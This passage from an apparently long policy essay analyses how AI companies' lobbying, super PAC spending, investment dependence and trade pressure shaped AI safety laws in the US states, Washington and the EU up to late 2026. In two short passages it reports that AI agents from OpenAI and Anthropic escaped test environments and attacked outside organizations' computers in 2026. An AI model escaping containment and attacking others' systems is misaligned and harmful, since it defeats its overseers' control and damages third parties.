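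These sums are small for the companies concerned. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion when it reported spending $2.15 million. Economists have long puzzled over why companies spend so little. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued in "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) that firms would spend far more if money reliably bought policy.

Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but not the side it took, so rising spending does not necessarily mean more pressure against safety rules. Anthropic's filing covers export controls and children's online safety. OpenAI's includes cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and oversight of AI safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Some of this lobbying came from companies asking for rules.

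### Two rival funds in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors put much more money into the congressional elections, through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The larger donors fell into two camps. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave the same amount. Public First favors stricter rules. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

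*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces Leading the Future's approach to Fairshake, a committee that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large sum and spent it against a few opponents, hoping that other legislators would fear being targeted too. If this works, the threat can influence votes in Congress without much more spending.

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future therefore removed an expert opponent from the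 race without electing an ally.

The victory also lost the fund some of its support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million, and the fund's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Both funds then mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

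The results in November depend on how one counts them:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The most its network spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", beat her by about four points. *Crypto and AI's $250 million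 election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI money together backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. These losses do not show that the money hurt the candidates' chances, because the committees had mostly backed Republicans in those races and Republicans did badly across the country that night.

Public First helped elect the legislators who wrote two sweeping state AI laws, Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener. Leading the Future supported some politicians who do not share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supports state regulation of AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so in Peltzman's terms the voters' curve had become steep.

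But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, a threshold that Leading the Future's spokesman mentioned after the election. The donors would therefore need only 41 friendly senators to stop a safety law, even if most voters and most of the House wanted one and the president did not veto it.

### The order that Trump would not sign

Trump's executive order on pre-release review shows how access can influence policy without campaign advertising. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable of attacking computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating a response. Their draft invited developers to give their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out penalties, licensing and compulsory approval.

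Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured the plan. The White House arranged a signing ceremony for Thursday 21 May and invited technology executives. Some were on their way to Washington when Trump called it off.

Trump spoke with Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks no longer held his White House post but had attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a Politico report relayed by Kahn, Sacks then told the president he feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.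 Unnamed sources told Semafor that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

Musk wrote that the reports were false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" (PYMNTS, *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold*, 2026). His denial contradicts Semafor's sources but not necessarily Axios, which reported that the two men talked that night and did not report what Musk said. The evidence about Sacks is firmer because several outlets independently described him as the main opponent.

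Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that the main reason was that the president "just hates regulation". If so, he might have refused without any calls. But twelve days later, on 2 June, he privately signed an order that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes as nearly identical to a draft that leaked the day after the cancelled ceremony. Dislike of regulation cannot explain why he rejected one version and then accepted such a similar one, though it probably made him easier to persuade.

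The calls are the only reported event that fits the timing of the delay. Disputes inside the government could also have caused it, but they had been going on for weeks before the White House scheduled the ceremony. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its role in testing models, and the intelligence agencies wanted that role too. One industry source asked why the Treasury should lead the work on finding and fixing security flaws when it had no obvious expertise. That objection cannot have decided the matter, because the June order still put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains.

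The June order shortened the access period from 90 days to 30. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called the order "a scaled-back version" of the May draft, while Pompilio stresses how little changed. They can both be right if the shorter period was the main difference. Like the May draft, the order says that nothing in it allows compulsory licensing.

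The episode meets the four conditions for an override. Officials had evidence of a danger and a finished measure, the White House weakened the measure, and the president cited national competitiveness, a reason that mixes commerce with rivalry between states. It was a small override, since both versions left the decision to developers. Outsiders cannot tell how much the change mattered. The administration completed the testing framework by early August but was still keeping it secret in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, companies do not have to reveal whether they took part, although OpenAI volunteered that it had submitted its Astra model.

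Money alone does not explain the outcome, because two of the leading developers wanted the order signed. The outcome looks closer to Baumgartner's finding about allies in government, since the opponents could reach the president personally in the hours before he decided. The wider public had little influence at that point, although more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking for compulsory testing. A poll of Republican voters found 79% in favour of government testing before release, but the exact figure deserves some caution because the poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules.

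### Why Congress would not overrule the states

Developers and investors have done worse when they needed Congress to act. Preemption of state AI laws has failed there twice, even though it would greatly benefit a few companies and most voters would barely notice what they lost. Under Wilson's scheme, this would be client politics, where the few usually win.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of its budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He then negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. She withdrew from the deal and proposed deleting the ban, and in the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for deletion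 once he had lost. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left preemption out.

Preemption failed partly because its opponents were also organized. State officials had a concentrated interest in opposing it because they stood to lose their own powers. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had objected to the House version, and parents' groups and the music industry joined them. The companies also had to get a new law through Congress, where a determined minority can usually stop one. The same obstacles protect developers from a federal safety law.

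On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. A president cannot cancel a state law on his own, so he directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and other agencies to consider withholding grants. He also requested a proposal to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. The four-page proposal would have Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states their powers over child safety and the siting of data centres. Trade groups whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta praised it, according to AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*. Anthropic also funds the campaign for stricter rules, so companies do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation.

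## Dependence on investment, and the fear that firms will leave

A state that keeps its power to regulate AI may still choose not to use it. Its officials know that companies provide jobs and pay taxes, and they can work out for themselves what the state might lose if those companies moved away or invested less.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this kind of influence, called structural power, in "The Market as Prison" (1982). He argued that in a market economy, private managers decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. If a new rule makes an investment look less profitable, some managers will cancel it, people will lose their jobs, and voters will blame the government. Officials foresee this and hold back. The managers need not intend to punish anyone, or even talk to one another, because each is only looking after one company.

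Lobbying usually leaves evidence from before the policy changed, such as a letter, a meeting or a donation. Structural power may leave only an official's memo about jobs, or nothing at all if nobody drafted the rule. The best way to tell the two apart is to compare places. If structural power is at work, officials should concede more where an industry employs more people or could move more easily, even if companies lobby equally hard everywhere, and they should sometimes concede before any company complains.

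Lobbying and dependence on investment often work together. When a company warns that it will leave, it is lobbying, but officials listen because they depend on its investment. Heinrich, in *Beyond formal politics*, uses the term "epistemic business power" for firms' efforts to influence what policymakers believe, including about the consequences of regulating. Officials may therefore give way to a threat the company would never carry out.

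Whether a company could carry out a threat to leave depends partly on where its customers are. *The Structural Power of Business* points out that most research on business power concerns banks in Britain and the United States, and the rescues of 2008 are a good example. That October the US Treasury told nine large banks, including healthy ones, to accept public money. The chairman of Wells Fargo objected, but his bank took it. In Britain, HSBC turned down the government's money and used its own. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) explained the difference by where the banks did business. HSBC earned most of its profits abroad, so it could defy the British government. Wells Fargo depended on American customers and regulators. By this reasoning, a threat to move a headquarters is much weaker than a threat to give up a market.

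Business influence also depends on public attention. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summed up his research on company takeover rules in Europe and Japan as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where *salience* means how much the public cares about an issue. When few voters care, politicians tend to defer to managers' expertise and leave the details to small working groups. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position, and similarly found that it tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

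Public attention has to last, though. In Chile, student protests made possible a 2014 tax reform that business had long prevented, according to *Structural Power in Latin America*. But nobody marched for the reform while legislators were working out the details, and business won important concessions.

### California's first bill and its replacement

Structural power over AI should be strongest in California, because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. In August he narrowed the bill so that the state could fine a developer only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, according to *SB 1047 August 15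 Author Amendments Overview*.

That month OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision. He also pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so moving to another state would not have exempted OpenAI.

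The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but did not say that any might leave. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

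The law that Newsom signed a year later casts doubt on his main objection. SB 53, also by Wiener, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. If a law for the biggest developers gave false security in 2024, it should have done so in 2025. Newsom could reply that he now had a report from experts he had appointed, who recommended more transparency, and that a disclosure law promises the public less. But the main differences between the two measures were in what they required of companies:

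| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes, before training begins | Yes, for large developers, who must publish it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yes, every year | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
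| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must explain how they manage risks and follow their own published plan, but the law does not set a safety standard for them to meet.

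Wiener dropped some of these duties from SB 53 during 2025. In July the bill required audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing business time to grow. By September he had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. He had also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says these changes were made "to address opposition concerns". It names two business groups that opposed the bill and three, including the state Chamber of Commerce, that would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. Anthropic supported the bill.

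The loss of the audits is a fairly clear override, because legislators had a workable draft and weakened it after business groups objected. The shortage of auditors cannot explain the change, since the draft had already allowed for it. The veto is a less clear case. Newsom had a finished bill and accepted that the risk was real, but he gave a reason other than the economy, and his concern for innovation could reflect structural power, lobbying or a sincere belief that the bill was badly designed. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the veto followed fierce opposition involving 165 companies and organizations, so nobody can say whether Newsom would have vetoed the bill without the lobbying.

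In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organizations' computers. SB 53's narrower definition of an incident mostly limits mandatory reporting to events that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, so campaigners wanted the state to lower the threshold to cover attacks like these, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

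### New York and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that companies and startups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to make it more like California's SB 53. In December she proposed replacing it with the text of SB 53, almost word for word.

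The legislators won some of it back. Under the version they agreed, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They must also describe their safety measures in detail, and a new state office will oversee them. But the legislators lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, and the fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The law now covers developers based on their revenue rather than their spending on computing. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), this leaves out companies with plenty of investors' money but few sales. Hochul signed the bill that month.

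Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vagueness is a fair complaint about a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but it does not explain why the fines had to be cut by 90%. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, thought that business concerns had influenced her.

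None of the largest frontier developers has its headquarters in New York, so Hochul had less reason than Newsom to fear losing them, yet the two states ended up with similar laws. This suggests that a state's economic dependence on the developers mattered less than lobbying and the convenience of copying an existing law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* reports the sponsors' claim that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, though the sponsors had an obvious interest in stressing the opposition they faced.

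Colorado's law dealt with a different harm, discrimination. The 2024 act required companies using AI for important decisions, such as whom to hire, to take reasonable care to avoid it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but said he worried about its effect on the industry. Legislators then postponed it, and Polis and the attorney general urged them to rewrite it, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. In October 2025 Polis set up a working group. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that legislators adopted the group's proposal nearly word for word. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

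The new law removed the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people about the use of AI in important decisions and keep records, and the attorney general can fine them up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

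A lawsuit may also have influenced the outcome. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the original law, and a federal judge suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). The judge's order cannot explain the contents of the working group's proposal, which the group had published in mid-March. But the White House had singled out the law for criticism, and Colorado's officials may have expected a fight they would lose. Of all the state cases, this one looks most like Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because a small group settled the details of a technical law that few voters were following. It is also the best candidate for structural power because Polis had doubts early on, although businesses had been complaining to him as well.

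### Illinois, and California's change of mind

Illinois went further than California or New York. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The law also sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires developers to let employees report dangers anonymously, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The fines are no higher than New York's. Dougherty (2026), a reporter at Capitol News Illinois, cites legislators' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. If that is roughly right, a developer could not avoid all three laws without giving up a large share of its customers.

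Illinois has no leading frontier developer to lose, which fits the theory of structural power. But New York has little more to lose than Illinois and dropped stronger measures, so the theory cannot be the whole explanation.

California's change of mind is more informative, because the same governor had turned down the same measures. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to make developers install the "kill switch" that he had vetoed two years earlier. AI agents' attacks on outside computers had alarmed the public, as had the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that the technology could kill everyone. That month Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to check AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws help create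 an auditing profession but do not require developers to use it.

The report Newsom had ordered, which he presented in Washington on 18 November, proposes that step. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes its main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing both during training and after release. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI and order a developer to shut down a dangerous model.

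A shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. It would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. Developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report serious incidents. The report also suggests that the state, not the developer, might choose which auditor examines each model. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a state hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

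None of these proposals is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. If Culpepper is right, the proposals have a good chance of passing while voters are alarmed but will weaken if the legislature takes up the details after the alarm has faded. Newsom also had personal reasons to act, since he is likely to run for president in 2028 and contrasted his proposals with Donald Trump's approach. Public attention usually influences politicians through such ambitions, so Newsom's motives do not count against Culpepper's explanation.

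California's dependence on AI had, if anything, grown since the veto. Anthropic's shares began trading in the week that Newsom presented the report. *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) estimates that the listing gave nearly 600 employees more than $100 million each, and gains on that scale bring the state tax revenue. Newsom proposed tougher rules anyway, so the state's dependence cannot have made the 2024 veto automatic.

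### Has any developer left?

No frontier developer appears to have left California, or kept a model out of the state, because of SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, but he cited a state law about gender identity in schools. The next month he said that California should probably pass SB 1047. Because companies move for many reasons, blaming a move on AI regulation requires evidence that a particular rule caused it.

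This is only weak evidence that the threat was empty. SB 53 costs a large developer little, SB 1047 never took effect, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027. It is not yet known how developers would respond to a state law that could cost them a great deal.

Businesses have sometimes reacted to older laws. The economist Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that had to meet stricter air-pollution rules with counties that did not. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others, so county officials had reason to fear losing factories. The country as a whole lost fewer jobs, because some production probably moved from one county to another.

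Software companies can keep a product out of a state without moving any staff. A 2008 Illinois law lets individuals sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. Sony chose not to sell its robot dog in Illinois, and Google left the state out when it released a feature that matched users' selfies to paintings. Both products were minor, and the possible damages were large compared with what they could have earned. A leading AI model earns far more in a state than a robot dog does, and the new AI laws limit fines to a few million dollars at most. A developer would therefore have little reason to withdraw its main product, though it might hold back a feature. Unlimited liability would make a withdrawal more likely.

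In Europe, where fines can be set as a percentage of worldwide sales, companies have gone further. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might leave if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU, citing uncertainty about its regulations, though the dispute was mainly about privacy law.

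### How much of the economy depends on AI

When a firm moves from one state to another, the country as a whole loses little. Federal officials fear instead that a rule would slow AI investment everywhere. The damage would depend on how much of the economy's growth comes from AI, and economists disagree widely about that.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of GDP growth. The rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Investment in this equipment and software includes a lot that is unrelated to AI, so 92% is an upper estimate of AI's direct share of growth.

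Imports are a bigger problem. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and servers. Government statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $70 million for imports, so GDP rises by only $30 million. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued in early 2026 that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, because much of the spending added to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead.

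Economists also disagree about what would have happened without the boom. Furman thought that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, which might have made up for roughly half of the lost growth. Any estimate for 2026 depends on the same assumptions about imports and growth without the boom.

The stock market's dependence on AI is easier to see. By late 2025 seven big technology companies, all investing heavily in AI or selling the equipment for it, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That share overstates AI's weight, because Apple mostly sells phones and Amazon has a large retail business. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that AI-related shares had produced about three-quarters of the index's returns since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Gita Gopinath, formerly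 the second-highest official at the International Monetary Fund, calculated that a crash as large as the one after 2000 would wipe out about $20 trillion of American households' wealth. A fall in share prices could therefore reduce consumer spending even if Hatzius is right that building data centres adds little to GDP.

Officials act on the economic figures they believe. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. His reasoning closely matches Lindblom's description of an official who holds back because he foresees economic damage. Sacks had other reasons to oppose new rules, but officials without those reasons could still find this argument persuasive.

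The same dependence could make officials more careful. If AI shares support pensions and consumer spending, a serious accident that frightened investors could cost the country far more than a testing requirement would. BSE similarly cost Britain more than early precautions would have.

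## Trade pressure and rivalry between countries

Companies can play countries off against each other, as they can with American states, and foreign governments can press for weaker rules themselves. A simple game shows when competition between countries weakens their rules.

### Two countries choosing their rules

Suppose two countries each have an industry worth $10 billion a year, and each must choose strict or lax safety rules. Lax rules lead to accidents that cost that country $3 billion. If one country is lax and the other strict, $4 billion of business moves to the lax one. The table shows what each country ends up with, in billions of dollars.

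| | Country B is strict | Country B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A is strict** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 11 |
| **Country A is lax** | A gets 11, B gets 6 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

Country A does better with lax rules whatever country B does. Its payoff is 11 instead of 10 if B is strict, and 7 instead of 6 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both choose lax rules and get 7, although both would have gotten 10 under strict rules.

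The outcome depends on whether the business that would move is worth more than the harm that lax rules do at home. If only $2 billion of business would move, a country that relaxed its rules alone would get 9 instead of 10, and a strict country with a lax neighbour would get 8 instead of 7, so both would choose strict rules. More harmful accidents could also lead both to choose strict rules, but only if the harm fell on the country that allowed them. Suppose lax rules do $6 billion of harm and half of it falls on the other country. Each government weighs $3 billion of harm at home against $4 billion of new business, so both choose lax rules and each ends up with only 4.

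Governments can agree to make lax rules less attractive. If strict countries restrict trade with lax ones, as the treaty protecting the ozone layer allows, a country that relaxes its rules alone may lose more than it gains.

The game also assumes that a firm can move to the lax country and keep selling in the strict one. This is often true when rules govern how a factory operates, but not when they govern the product itself, because product rules also apply to imports. The political scientist David Vogel built on this difference in *Trading Up* (1995), which described the "California effect". American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers needed Californian buyers and preferred not to build two versions of every car, so they had less reason to resist strict limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's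 level. German carmakers that already met American standards similarly supported stricter limits in Europe.

Vogel's effect occurs only when a market is too big for firms to abandon and a product is expensive to make in several versions. Even where those conditions are missing, firms may move less than governments fear. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. A government may still give way if it believes the effects are large, or if another government threatens to punish it.

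### American cigarettes in Asia

In the early 1980s Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand kept out nearly all foreign cigarettes, using tariffs, import bans and state tobacco monopolies. Americans were smoking less, and American manufacturers wanted new customers. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose sanctions on countries that it thinks treat American exporters unfairly. The Reagan administration opened a case against Japan in 1985 and threatened Taiwan and South Korea. Japan and Taiwan agreed to open their markets in 1986, and South Korea did so in 1988.

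In July 1986 Jesse Helms, a senator from the tobacco-growing state of North Carolina, explicitly linked cigarette sales to trade policy in a letter to Japan's prime minister. He suggested that American cigarette brands should have 20% of the Japanese market within 18 months, and said this would help Japan's friends in Congress hold off measures against Japanese trade.

Thailand resisted, and in 1989 American exporters asked their government to act. The dispute went to a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade. Thailand argued that American cigarettes contained additives that might make them more harmful, and the World Health Organization warned that multinational companies' marketing would lead more people to smoke. The panel ruled against Thailand in 1990. It accepted that smoking was a serious danger and that a country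 could put health before trade, but only through measures that were "necessary". The panel reasoned that Thailand could reduce smoking by banning all cigarette advertising or requiring warning labels, without protecting its own monopoly from competition.

In *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia* (1996), the economists Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai compared smoking over time in the four countries and in other Asian countries, allowing for lasting differences between them. They estimated that by 1991, people in the four countries were smoking nearly 10% more cigarettes each than they would have if the markets had stayed closed. The estimate assumes that without the American threats, smoking would have followed the same trend as in the comparison countries. It is still the best evidence that the policy harmed people's health. The American government pursued the policy while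 campaigning against smoking at home.

The case is a less clear example of an override than it first appears. The import barriers protected the revenue of state monopolies that sold cigarettes, so health was at most one reason for them. Although the trade threat removed a barrier that had kept smoking down, the health ministry replaced it with rules that were easier to defend. Thailand let in foreign cigarettes after the ruling but kept its ban on advertising them, and in 1992 it passed two tobacco control laws. Over the next two decades, the share of Thai adults who smoked fell from about a third to about a fifth.

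### The beef that Europe kept out

The European Community prohibited growth hormones in cattle during the 1980s, after scandals over hormone residues in veal had alarmed consumers. From 1989 it also banned imports of meat from animals treated with them, which shut out most American beef. The United States responded with tariffs on about $100 million of European goods a year.

Appeal judges at the World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, then ruled against Europe in 1998 because the ban did not rest on a proper assessment of the risk. When Europe kept the ban, arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on a smaller amount. Europe commissioned new studies and wrote the ban into law again in 2003. In 2009 Europe agreed with the United States to import more beef from untreated cattle. The United States later lifted its tariffs,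 and the ban remains in force.

Europe had little to lose by resisting. It was selling nearly $200 billion of goods a year to the United States, and the tariffs covered less than a tenth of one percent of those exports. Thailand had far more to lose in a dispute with a much larger customer. The ban also protected European farmers from competition, so there were commercial interests on both sides. And if American regulators were right that the hormones were safe, Europeans paid more for beef without becoming any safer. The case shows only that a large market can keep a rule its trading partners dislike, whether or not the rule is a good one.

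### Europe's AI law

The European Union has a large market, and its AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI there, so Vogel's theory implies that the law should be fairly secure. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, while Meta refused. But EU governments worried that the law would hold back European companies.

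France's change of mind is the clearest example. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that France itself had proposed extending the law to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million to build such models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Macron's digital minister, warned that the law "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. O's access to Macron makes this partly a case of lobbying, but France's interest in the rules had also changed, because it now had a developer to protect. Despite the three governments' opposition, the law kept binding duties for these models.

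After the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, European companies, Mario Draghi and the American government pressed the EU to relax it. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September 2025 Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in critical infrastructure and health care. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, he had blamed part of Europe's economic weakness on heavy and overlapping regulation. The American government opposed the law more broadly. President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules that hurt American companies, and the American mission in Brussels objected to the code for general-purpose models.

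In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring another 16 months to comply, until December 2027, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Makers of products that contain AI would get another 12 months, until August 2028. The Commission also proposed delaying a duty to label AI-generated content. The organisations writing the technical standards were behind schedule, so without a delay companies would have had to comply before the standards spelling out the requirements were finished.

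The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. It adopted both new dates for those duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. It kept the earlier bans on practices such as social scoring and did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order them to reduce serious risks and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide sales.

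The EU's delay of the high-risk duties was partly a case of economic interests overriding safety rules. The law was finished, governments had agreed on the risks, and European leaders openly gave competitiveness as a reason for relaxing it. But the missing standards were a real problem that would have justified some delay on their own. The EU seems to have given more ground to its own industry than to a foreign government. Thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers would have had to meet the postponed duties. The duties that stayed, despite Washington's objections, fall on a few developers, most of them American. The EU may also have kept these because it thought the most capable models posed the more urgent danger.

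### The summits turn to growth

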